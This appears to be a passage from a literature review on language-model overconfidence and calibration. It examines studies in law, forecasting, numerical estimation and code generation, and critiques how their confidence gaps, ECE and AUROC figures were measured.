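Exam results are reasonable evidence that stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, because exams are a fairly easy setting in which to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they are weak evidence of how large the gap between confidence and accuracy would be in a hospital. A model that always stated 90% confidence would be about 1 point overconfident at GPT-4o's accuracy on the US exam and 70 points overconfident at the accuracy found on MIMIC. Neither figure represents the overconfidence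 of language models in medicine as a whole.

### Law

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about US federal court cases. They took each model's answer with randomness turned off, sampled ten more answers with randomness on, and used the share that agreed with the first answer as the model's confidence, rather than asking it how sure it was.

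All four models were overconfident. Pooled expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, because it repeated its errors more consistently. The table shows GPT-4's ECE with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Question about the case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
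|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.074 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.000 | 0.362 | 0.133 |
| What is its citation? | 0.113 | 0.143 | 0.104 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.302 |

Dahl and colleagues conclude that calibration is worse for lower courts, but these figures support that only for some questions. When asked who wrote an opinion, GPT-4 was worst calibrated for the Supreme Court, although it was most accurate there. It named the right author 20% of the time, which together with the expected calibration error (ECE) implies an average agreement between samples of about 64%. The paper observes that models over-report the best-known names. There are few Supreme Court justices, so a model can easily name the same famous one repeatedly.

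GPT-4 also did badly at judging whether two Supreme Court cases agreed in doctrine. It was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the expected calibration error of 0.369 implies about 91% agreement.

A low ECE could be equally misleading. PaLM 2 got essentially every district court citation wrong but had an ECE of 0.002. Its sampled answers almost never matched its original answer, so its confidence was close to zero, in line with its accuracy. A researcher could tell from ten samples that the citation was unreliable, but a lawyer who asked once would get the citation without any sign of that low confidence.

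Newer systems still make confident legal errors. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave 60 anonymized contract disputes under Indian law to ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and Perplexity, which searches the web. The prompt told each system to act as a senior judge, give a definitive verdict and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Wrong verdicts with a confidence rating of 9 or higher made up 6.7% of ChatGPT's verdicts (4 of 60), 15.0% of Perplexity's (9 of 60) and 31.7% of Meta AI's (19 of 60).

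Meta AI's mean confidence rating was 9.1. It got at least 19 verdicts wrong, so its accuracy was at most 68%. If 9.1 means 91%, it was overconfident by at least 22 points. The study provides no evidence that the systems would be as confident without the role of judge, and John and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have raised their confidence.

Ten of the cases involved a 2018 amendment that made it more common for courts to order a party to carry out a contract. ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Ten cases are too few to rank the systems, but all three did worse than on basic questions of contract formation, where accuracy was 80% to 100%. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the newer statute, which is plausible but untested. The law was also unsettled, because India's Supreme Court had recalled its own 2022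 ruling on whether the amendment covers older contracts. A careful lawyer might have declined to give the definitive verdict that the prompt demanded.

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) used real decisions instead of invented disputes. Saka gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had them estimate the probability that the Court had found a violation.

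| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.830 | 0.197 | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.851 | 0.207 | 0.205 |

AUROC here is the chance that a case with a violation received a higher probability than a case without one. It measures how well a model predicts the Court's decisions, not how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.837, so the language models had no clear advantage. The ECE is also calculated from the probability of a violation, not from confidence in the chosen verdict. Saka, who works at a legal AI company, still describes Claude as mildly overconfident.

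The sample makes that interpretation less certain. Saka chose 100 cases with a violation and 100 without, but the Court found a violation in about 90% of the full test set. A model that correctly expected most applicants to win would look miscalibrated on the balanced sample. This happened when Saka combined the models' scores for individual paragraphs with the 90% base rate, which raised ECE to about 0.46 for both models. The judgments are also public, so the outcomes may have been in the models' training data.

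### Questions about the future

Forecasting questions can rule out that kind of leakage. If a model's training data ends in September and a question is settled in November, the data can't contain the outcome, so the model has to estimate it. On older questions, the model may have memorized the outcome. That would raise its accuracy and could also make it look well calibrated, because it would give memorized answers with high confidence and they would be correct.

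Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, applied this idea to Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of yes-or-no questions. Nel sampled 300 questions on subjects such as sports, politics and entertainment. All were settled after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models tested. Such a test soon becomes outdated because newer models may have read about those events.

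| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 points | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 points | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 points | 27.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 points | 32.4% |

Answering "no" to every question would have been right 60% of the time, and no model beat that by 10 points. The models' confidence was lower than is typical on medical exams, but still too high. With 300 questions, chance can move accuracy by about 5 points either way, so Claude's average gap between confidence and accuracy could be zero. Its most confident answers were still wrong about twice as often as its stated confidence implied. In small forecasting tests by Cash and colleagues, on football results and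 Academy Awards, the chatbots were also close to calibrated on average.

Nel's headline ECEs, which range from 0.120 for Claude to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, are less reliable. The prompt asked for an answer and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 put that probability above 50% on 299 questions but answered "yes" on only 69. It had evidently reported confidence in its own answer, whether "yes" or "no", so the calculation treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% chance of "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, and Claude hardly at all, which could explain much of Claude's lead in ECE.

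This problem does not affect the mean confidences in the table. A 20% chance of "yes" counts as 80% confidence in "no", so the means are the same under either reading of the prompt. They support Nel's finding that the models were overconfident on average, but not the claim that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. That claim is based on GPT-5.2's ECE, and Nel did not test GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning.

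Nel also compares the models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and gives the superforecasters' ECE as 0.03 to 0.05. The comparison is rough because the superforecasters did not answer these 300 questions.

### Intervals for numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, a forecaster can give a range and the probability that it contains the true value. If a model's 90% intervals are calibrated, nine in ten of them contain the true value. In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues fixed the width of the range and asked the model for the probability. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used a test called FermiEval that fixed the probability and let the model choose the range.

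The test used 500 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad school competition. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so 13 means 10¹³. The main tests covered small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so they provide limited evidence about larger ones. On average, the 99% intervals contained the correct answer only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from the token probabilities of the possible whole-number answers.

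| Requested level | Stated intervals containing the truth | Token-probability intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The stated intervals contained the true value about equally often whatever confidence level the researchers requested, so GPT-4o-mini's intervals fell 27 points short at the 90% level and 35 points short at the 99% level. Its token probabilities reflected much more uncertainty than its stated intervals and fell only 5 points short at the 90% level.

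Epstein and colleagues propose that a model sees only a slice of its own distribution of possible answers, as if through a tunnel. If the slice holds a share β of the full distribution and the model reports the middle part of that slice, then:

share of intervals containing the truth = β × requested level

For GPT-4o-mini, the result at the 99% level gives a β of about 0.65, which predicts 58% at the 90% level and 61% at the 95% level. The observed figures were 63% and 59%. That is a fair fit, but the simpler explanation that the model gives much the same range at every requested level fits at least as well. The tunnel theory also assumes that the full distribution is accurate, so it would count any error in the model's knowledge as a narrow view.

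A correction from outside the model worked better than either kind of interval. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the correct answer fell outside the model's ranges on 500 separate questions, then widened every new range by a fixed amount chosen to reach the requested level. This brought all the models in the main test close to their targets. The method, called conformal prediction, guarantees the requested level on average if the new questions resemble the old ones. It doesn't show which estimates are doubtful, because it widens every range equally.

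## Overconfidence reported in papers that propose a remedy

Researchers who propose a remedy for overconfidence need to show that it improves a model. They don't need to measure how overconfident models are in general, and the remedy looks more effective if the untreated model is very overconfident. This matters for coding research because six of the seven papers that Barkan and colleagues cite for overconfidence in other contexts propose a method. The seventh, by Sun and colleagues, compares models with people.

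Two of the six are Xu and colleagues' study of confidence without answers and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is about reward models. The other four are about retrieval, refusal and two kinds of further training. Kaddour and colleagues cite three papers: Sun and colleagues' study, a paper on models that act as judges, and one of the four just mentioned.

### Certain and wrong

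Retrieval, in which a search system adds relevant documents to a model's prompt, can improve the model's answers. But it takes time, and a poor document can mislead the model. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, therefore wanted models to use retrieval only when unsure.

They gave five models questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. The prompt told the model to answer in a few words and add "certain" if it was sure the answer was right or "uncertain" if it was not. Ni and colleagues define overconfidence as the share of all answers that are certain and wrong. To convert this to the usual gap between confidence and accuracy, count "certain" as 100% confidence and "uncertain" as 0%:

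overconfidence = share certain − share right = share certain and wrong − share uncertain and right

| Model | Natural Questions: certain | Right | Gap | HotpotQA: certain | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 97.2% | 26.3% | +70.9 points | 94.3% | 14.5% | +79.8 points |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 83.2% | 29.9% | +53.3 points | 55.2% | 11.9% | +43.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 81.0% | 40.0% | +41.0 points | 78.1% | 23.3% | +54.8 points |
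| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 70.8% | 38.5% | +32.3 points | 43.2% | 19.5% | +23.7 points |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 49.0% | +32.1 points | 65.6% | 32.0% | +33.6 points |

The conversion is crude, since a model could reasonably call an answer certain at 90%. The marking may also have widened the gaps, because an answer counted as right only if it contained the reference answer. But neither problem easily explains why GPT-4 was right on only 55% of the Natural Questions answers it called certain. It was right on 24% of those it called uncertain, and its AUROC works out at about 0.59. GPT-4 was overconfident but better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as Barkan and colleagues found for most models on code.

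HotpotQA was harder for every model, but overconfidence didn't always increase. For ChatGPT and Llama 2, the share of answers marked as certain fell by about 28 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 18 or 19. Their overconfidence therefore shrank on the harder questions, the opposite of the hard-easy effect.

The remedies were changes to the prompt. The most reliable one warned the model that it would be punished for calling a wrong answer certain and asked it to explain its answer. On 500 sampled Natural Questions items, this cut the gap between how often GPT-4 was certain and how often it was right from 27 points to 2. But its "certain" or "uncertain" label matched the answer's correctness in 67% of cases both before and after. Wrong answers labelled certain fell from 30.0% to 17.4% of the total, while right answers labelled uncertain rose from 2.8% to 15.6%, so the two kinds of error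 nearly cancelled out in the average.

Another prompt told the model "I do not think your answer is right" and asked again whether it was certain. Llama 2 was still scored on its original answers, so its accuracy on Natural Questions did not change, but the share of answers it called certain fell from 83% to 3%. It went from 53 points overconfident to 27 points underconfident. Vicuna responded less to the warning about punishment and still called 98% of its answers certain.

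Selective retrieval also worked fairly well. With the combined prompt, ChatGPT looked up a document for 23% of the sampled Natural Questions items and got 55.6% right, compared with 50.6% with the ordinary prompt and a document every time. Most of that advantage came from the prompt, since ChatGPT got 53.6% right with the combined prompt and no documents.

### Agreement after ordinary fine-tuning

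Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, tried to teach models to express uncertainty. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to answer every question, even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In R-Tuning, the base model first attempts the training questions. The researchers then train it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where its attempt was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. They used three base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

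The paper mostly treats overconfidence as already established. It cites Kadavath and colleagues, among others, for the claim that models overestimate their abilities, although Kadavath and colleagues mainly found that large base models are well calibrated on suitable multiple-choice questions. The paper's main results are refusal rates, accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer, and average precision, which depends on how well confidence ranks the answers.

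An appendix to the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the figures needed to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from models that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning, took the most common answer, and used its share of the ten as the model's confidence. The questions came from MMLU and from ParaRel, a set of simple facts such as a person's citizenship. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, confidence exceeded accuracy by 13 to 24 points, with an average of 18.

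This way of measuring confidence creates part of the gap. A program that picks one of four letters at random is right 25% of the time, but in ten tries its most common letter accounts for 42% of the picks on average, so it appears 17 points overconfident. The smallest model's results on MMLU were close to this, with 25.5% accuracy and 46.2% agreement on subjects it had trained on. The gap is harder to attribute to the measurement where the models were more accurate. On ParaRel questions of the kinds used in training, the largest model got 66% right with 79% agreement.

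A version of R-Tuning that labels training questions by how much the model's sampled answers disagree reduced expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.20–0.29 to 0.02–0.21. The smallest model's gap stayed at 0.21 on the MMLU subjects it was trained on, which is unsurprising if the model was mostly guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also asked questions with no right answer, such as why mice can catch cats. The base models declined only 2% to 28% of these, even though the prompt said they could refuse, and R-Tuning raised the rate to between 87% and 99%. This is good evidence that the untreated models answered when they shouldn't, but it doesn't measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing too much. When the 7-billion-parameter model was instead trained to replace unknown answers with a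 refusal, it answered only 10% of the MMLU questions in its training subjects and got 46% of those right.

### Small models chosen for their overconfidence

In *Can We Trust LLMs?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B because both were seriously overconfident. The models answered four sets of multiple-choice questions and four sets of questions about whether a text was positive or negative, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

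Before the remedy, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.143 to 0.722. If confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin, mean confidence on all eight sets was between 84% and 93% for Llama 2 and between 91% and 98% for Vicuna, while accuracy ranged from 12% to 74%. In that case, the models' confidence was high almost regardless of the task, and the gap between confidence and accuracy varied mostly because accuracy did.

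The prompt may have contributed to the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It explains what a confidence level means using only one example, 80%, and the untreated models had to answer without first reasoning step by step. Other tests of stated confidence have shown that changes like these can change the gap substantially.

The remedy is to train the small model on step-by-step explanations, written by GPT-4, that reach the right answer. Averaged over the eight sets, Llama 2's accuracy rose by 18 points and its ECE fell from 0.371 to 0.228. Vicuna's accuracy rose by 17 points and its ECE fell from 0.352 to 0.142. If confidence had stayed the same and remained above accuracy, the rise in accuracy alone would have lowered ECE by about 0.18 for Llama 2 and 0.17 for Vicuna, enough to account for all of Llama 2's drop in ECE and most of Vicuna's. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 gave far fewer wrong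 answers after training, but it still stated more than 80% confidence in every one of them.

Yang and colleagues attribute overconfidence mainly to models having few parameters. If they are right, results from two 7-billion-parameter models are poor evidence about much larger ones. Sun and colleagues argue instead that adding parameters or training data is unlikely to remove overconfidence. They found that more knowledgeable models were less overconfident when certain, but their accuracy fell more steeply as their stated confidence dropped.

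### Overconfidence as a premise

Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, rely on earlier work for the claim that language models are overconfident. They cite Xiong and colleagues, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, and Yang and colleagues' paper on the two small models. Barkan and colleagues also cite the Yang paper, so their list includes some of the same evidence twice.

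Krishnan and colleagues mainly compare how well uncertainty ranks a model's answers. Their three main measures are the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, a score for selective answering, and a rank correlation between uncertainty and the quality of the text. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma 2B, and calculated uncertainty in four ways, including token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Before any fine-tuning, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.84 across the models, uncertainty measures and two question sets.

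One proposed remedy changes the training objective to reward high entropy on tokens the model gets wrong and low entropy on those it gets right. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the AUROC of Llama 2 7B's token entropy from 0.625 to 0.696 on conversational questions and from 0.814 to 0.829 on trivia. AUROC measures how well entropy separates correct from incorrect outputs, so these gains don't show how overconfident the model was beforehand.

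*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025), which Kaddour and colleagues cite, examines language models that judge other models' output, a common use among developers. It reports that the judges' confidence is significantly higher than their accuracy. The paper introduces TH-Score, a measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, and a remedy that combines several models, which it reports improves both calibration and accuracy. TH-Score is new, so its values are not directly comparable with a gap in percentage points. Judging is closer to coding than trivia is, because a judge examines finished work much as a model does when it reviews a completed patch.

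### Which citations carry the claim

| Paper | Cited by | Evidence of overconfidence before the remedy | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues | Gaps of 24 to 80 points, if "certain" means 100% | Five models, including GPT-4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues | Gaps of 13 to 24 points, partly created by the measure | Three models of up to 13 billion parameters |
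| Yang and colleagues | Both | ECE of 0.14 to 0.72 | Two 7-billion-parameter models, chosen for overconfidence |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues | Taken from earlier papers | Three models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Tian, Han and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues | Reported for verdicts on other models' output | Models used as judges |

Of the four remedy papers that Barkan and colleagues cite here, the one by Ni and colleagues gives the best evidence of overconfidence. They tested a range of models, including the strongest one available to them, and reported enough to calculate both the gap and the discrimination. Yang and colleagues establish severe overconfidence in two weak models. The R-Tuning paper adds a little evidence, and its clearest result concerns refusals. Krishnan and colleagues' paper should not count as independent evidence of overconfidence, though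 its results support Barkan and colleagues' other finding, that models discriminate better than chance.

Sun and colleagues' study is stronger evidence for the claim about overconfidence than any of these four, because it reports each model's mean confidence and accuracy and compares them with people's. Barkan and colleagues also cite three studies that measured confidence directly, by Xiong and colleagues, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, and Cash and colleagues, but not for this claim.

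The timing also differs, because Barkan and colleagues asked for confidence before an attempt, while in these four papers the confidence accompanies an answer or comes from generating one. Xu and colleagues did ask in advance, and found GPT-4o 11 points underconfident on SimpleQA. The agreement that Barkan and colleagues describe is therefore much more about models being too confident in general than about models overestimating their chances beforehand.

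Kaddour and colleagues make the narrower, accurate claim that Yang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found high confidence "even on incorrect answers". In Yang and colleagues' baseline results, at least 85% of the wrong answers in every set had more than 80% confidence. A perfectly calibrated model can also be highly confident in some wrong answers, but Yang and colleagues' models were overconfident because they made more errors at that level than their confidence implied.

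The four papers cited by Barkan and colleagues report results only for older models, the strongest of which is a GPT-4 version from November 2023. Later studies using other questions have found overconfidence in newer models, but often much less. For example, the gaps Nel found on forecasting questions were at most 16 points, and GPT-5's ECE on Boie and colleagues' medical questions was 0.063. Neither study repeats the tests in the remedy papers, so the difference could come from the questions as well as the models. The gaps of 50 points or more in the older papers are therefore a poor guide to how overconfident a current model would be.

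## Overconfidence measured in code generation

One advantage of measuring overconfidence in code, rather than in diagnoses or legal verdicts, is that researchers can run the code. A program that passes its tests counts as correct, however the model wrote it. Tests can miss bugs or fail good code because of a network fault, but they are usually a better standard than comparison with a reference text.

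### Confidence in finished code

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5 Instruct, and a smaller open model, CodeGen2, on writing a Python function from a description, filling in one missing line, and fixing a one-line bug. For each piece of code, they recorded four measures of the model's confidence: the product of the token probabilities, the average token probability, P(True), and a percentage the model stated when asked.

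The table gives GPT-3.5's ECE on each measure. The second repair set has no tests, so only code identical to the known fix counts as correct.

| Task and test set | Right | Product | Average | P(True) | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions (MBPP) | 72.0% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Functions (HumanEval) | 64.6% | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Missing lines (DyPyBench) | 33.2% | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
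| Repairs (Defects4J) | 19.2% | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Repairs (ManySStubs4J) | 20.3% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

Some of these errors reflect underconfidence and others overconfidence. On MBPP, the product of the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.71, about what a model would get if it had almost no confidence in any answer and 72% were right. The product was this low because functions contain many tokens. The average token probability does not shrink with length, but it was far too high on single lines. On Defects4J, it must have been about 92%, although only 19% of the repairs worked.

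GPT-3.5's stated confidence was too high on every task. Assuming it exceeded accuracy in every confidence bin, mean confidence was between 73% and 89% on the five sets, while accuracy ranged from 19% to 72%. Confidence therefore varied much less than accuracy, and GPT-3.5 was much more overconfident on repairs than on functions mainly because it failed at most repairs.

P(True) looks excellent on repairs, with an ECE of 0.04, but ECE does not measure discrimination. To check for that, Spiess and colleagues used a skill score. With a for accuracy:

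skill score = 1 − Brier score / [a(1 − a)]

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always gives the overall success rate scores 0. P(True) scored 0.05 on Defects4J and −0.01 on the other repair set, so GPT-3.5 probably gave most repairs a similar, suitably low probability. Before correction, no measure scored above about 0.05 on any task, and most scored below zero.

The correction was Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, A and B, to past results:

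corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × s + B)))

Here s is the original confidence or its logarithm. The researchers fitted the curve on four fifths of the data and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had covered all the data. Average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

Much of this improvement is less useful than it looks. If a confidence measure carries no information about correctness, Platt scaling moves every value close to the overall success rate, and ECE falls almost to zero. This happened to GPT-3.5's stated confidence, whose skill score after scaling was between −0.09 and 0.02. The token probabilities were still somewhat informative, with skill scores of up to 0.15 on HumanEval. Spiess and colleagues report that Germany's weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

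The results also depended on how a right answer was defined. Of the missing lines that GPT-3.5 filled in, 33% passed the tests and 24% were identical to the original. Nearly half the lines that passed were different from the original, and some identical lines failed because the tests were unreliable. For the OpenAI models, the product of token probabilities had a skill score of 0.31 to 0.43 at predicting an identical line. The best skill score for predicting whether the code would pass its tests was only about 0.09. Token probability is thus a better sign that a model has reproduced the programmer's line, which may itself contain bugs, than that the code works.

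These models are old, but raw token probabilities from newer ones can be just as poor. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, tested three more recent open models, including Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They point out that a single correction can make confidence right on average but leave it too high on complex problems and too low on simple ones. They therefore varied the correction by features such as complexity, code length and programming language. This raised the skill score by up to 1.03 over raw token probabilities and up to 0.37 over ordinary corrections. Skill can't exceed 1, so where the gain was 1.03, the raw probabilities must have scored −0.03 or lower, which is worse than a constant guess.

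### Predicting success before writing code

Barkan and colleagues showed each model 1,140 Python tasks from a test called BigCodeBench, told it not to solve them, and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. They also warned it that failing later would have serious consequences. The model then attempted each task in response to a separate prompt.

Every Llama, GPT and Claude model in the experiment was overconfident, and most had an AUROC above 0.5. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Capability here means a model's average score on four capability tests, though the more capable Claude models are also mostly newer.

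BigCodeBench is one of the four tests, so a model with a higher average tends to solve more of these tasks, which by itself narrows the gap. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because higher accuracy does not automatically raise AUROC, and the gap did not narrow similarly in more capable GPT and Llama models. However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models, so they were improving from a weak starting point.

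### Choosing which jobs to take

The second experiment measured the cost of overconfidence. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each for a BigCodeBench task. For each one, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code lost $1, and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

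Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so exactly half the contracts were solvable. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released later, they replaced some tasks to keep this balance. Because accuracy is fixed at 50%, models can differ in overconfidence only because their confidence differs. Few coding experiments control for accuracy this way. However, the selection leaves out tasks that only some models could do, which probably makes the solvable ones easier to recognize.

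A model's average earnings depend on how selective it is:

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines every contract. A model that accepts all the solvable contracts and no others earns $0.50 per contract. One that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns $0.20.

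GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its AUROC had not improved and its average estimate had fallen only a little, but it earned more by turning down contracts it already rated as less promising. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly for the same reason.

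No model's average estimate fell to 50%, even though the models were told that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more careful afterwards.

The decisions themselves were fairly consistent. Each model mostly accepted a contract when its estimate was above some threshold. At the threshold, a rational decision-maker should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value a model places on having w dollars, and p is the threshold, then:

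p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

A model that maximizes average profit would accept a contract when its confidence of success is above 50%. The models generally required more confidence than that, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. On this interpretation, the models made sensible decisions based on estimates that were too high. If many estimates lay just above the threshold, this also explains why a small drop in confidence could cause a large drop in accepted contracts.

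But the equation assumes that a model's stated estimate matches the estimate that guides its choices. A model that stated 80% while acting as if its chance were 50% would have the same high threshold without being averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues recognize that the two may differ, but think this is less likely because stated estimates and decisions are closely linked. However, if every stated estimate were too high by a similar amount, the estimates would predict decisions just as well.

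### Estimates during longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix reported problems in real software projects. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after each call and judged its work after submitting it. Barkan and colleagues could test reasoning models with their reasoning switched on, which they could not do on the single-step tasks.

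Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models and settings, all from OpenAI.

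The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which improved the ranking. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but kept rising until the two groups were harder to tell apart. The reasoning models were no better than the others at estimating their chances of success, and some were worse.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend while the models were still working. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines in four files on average. Each model attempted the tasks as an agent, working in many steps with tools. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, and it could read the project's files but not run the code.

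The table shows overconfidence at each stage, in percentage points. The last two rows are for two ways of reviewing the same finished patch, the set of changes the first agent made.

| When the second agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| A quarter of the way through | +32 | +65 | +31 |
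| Halfway through | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| Three quarters of the way through | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After an ordinary review of the patch | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After a search for bugs in the patch | +26 | +40 | +20 |

After the ordinary review, the agents predicted success on 73%, 77% and 61% of tasks. These gaps are large even compared with those of much older models answering trivia. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could barely differ between easy and hard tasks.

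Claude's estimates three quarters of the way through were too low on average, an exception to the abstract's claim that all results show overconfidence. They averaged 17%, while Claude solved 27% of the tasks. The ECE at that point was 0.21, about twice the 0.10 gap between those two figures, so the estimates were still too high for some tasks and far too low for others.

As Claude became less confident, it also became worse at distinguishing the tasks it would solve from those it would fail. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 between the first and third checkpoints, and its estimates dropped by 46 points on tasks it went on to solve, compared with 38 points on those it failed. When the second agent reviewed the completed patches, its average estimate was 61%, 44 points higher than at the last checkpoint, although the tasks and the work were the same. Gemini is a partial exception, since its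 AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as its confidence fell.

Confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other, and the cause is uncertain. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work how confident it was, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to read the record so far and look for signs of confusion. An unfinished solution may look worse to a reader than to the agent that still has a plan for it. The studies also used different models and tasks.

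Discrimination was weak at every stage. Before the attempt, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After an ordinary review, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. The agents ranked the tasks slightly better before they had seen any solution, perhaps because a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. One agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed.

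With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% intervals for GPT and Claude before the attempt extend to 0.5 or below. The experiment provides strong evidence that the agents were overconfident but only weak evidence that they could tell success from failure.

### Searching for bugs

An ordinary reviewer tends to look for reasons why a patch is right. To counter this, Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to explore the surrounding code, search for flaws and unusual cases, and report them before giving an estimate. In one task, a project's search results lacked an identifier, and the patch added it to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer rated this one-line change at 85%, but it failed. The bug-finding agent noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the output, and rated the patch at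 25%.

A lower average does not show that the search usually works this way. Most patches failed, so subtracting the same amount from every estimate would also have improved calibration. The search adds information about individual patches only if it lowers confidence more for bad patches than for good ones.

| Model | Average drop, successful patches | Average drop, failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
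|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

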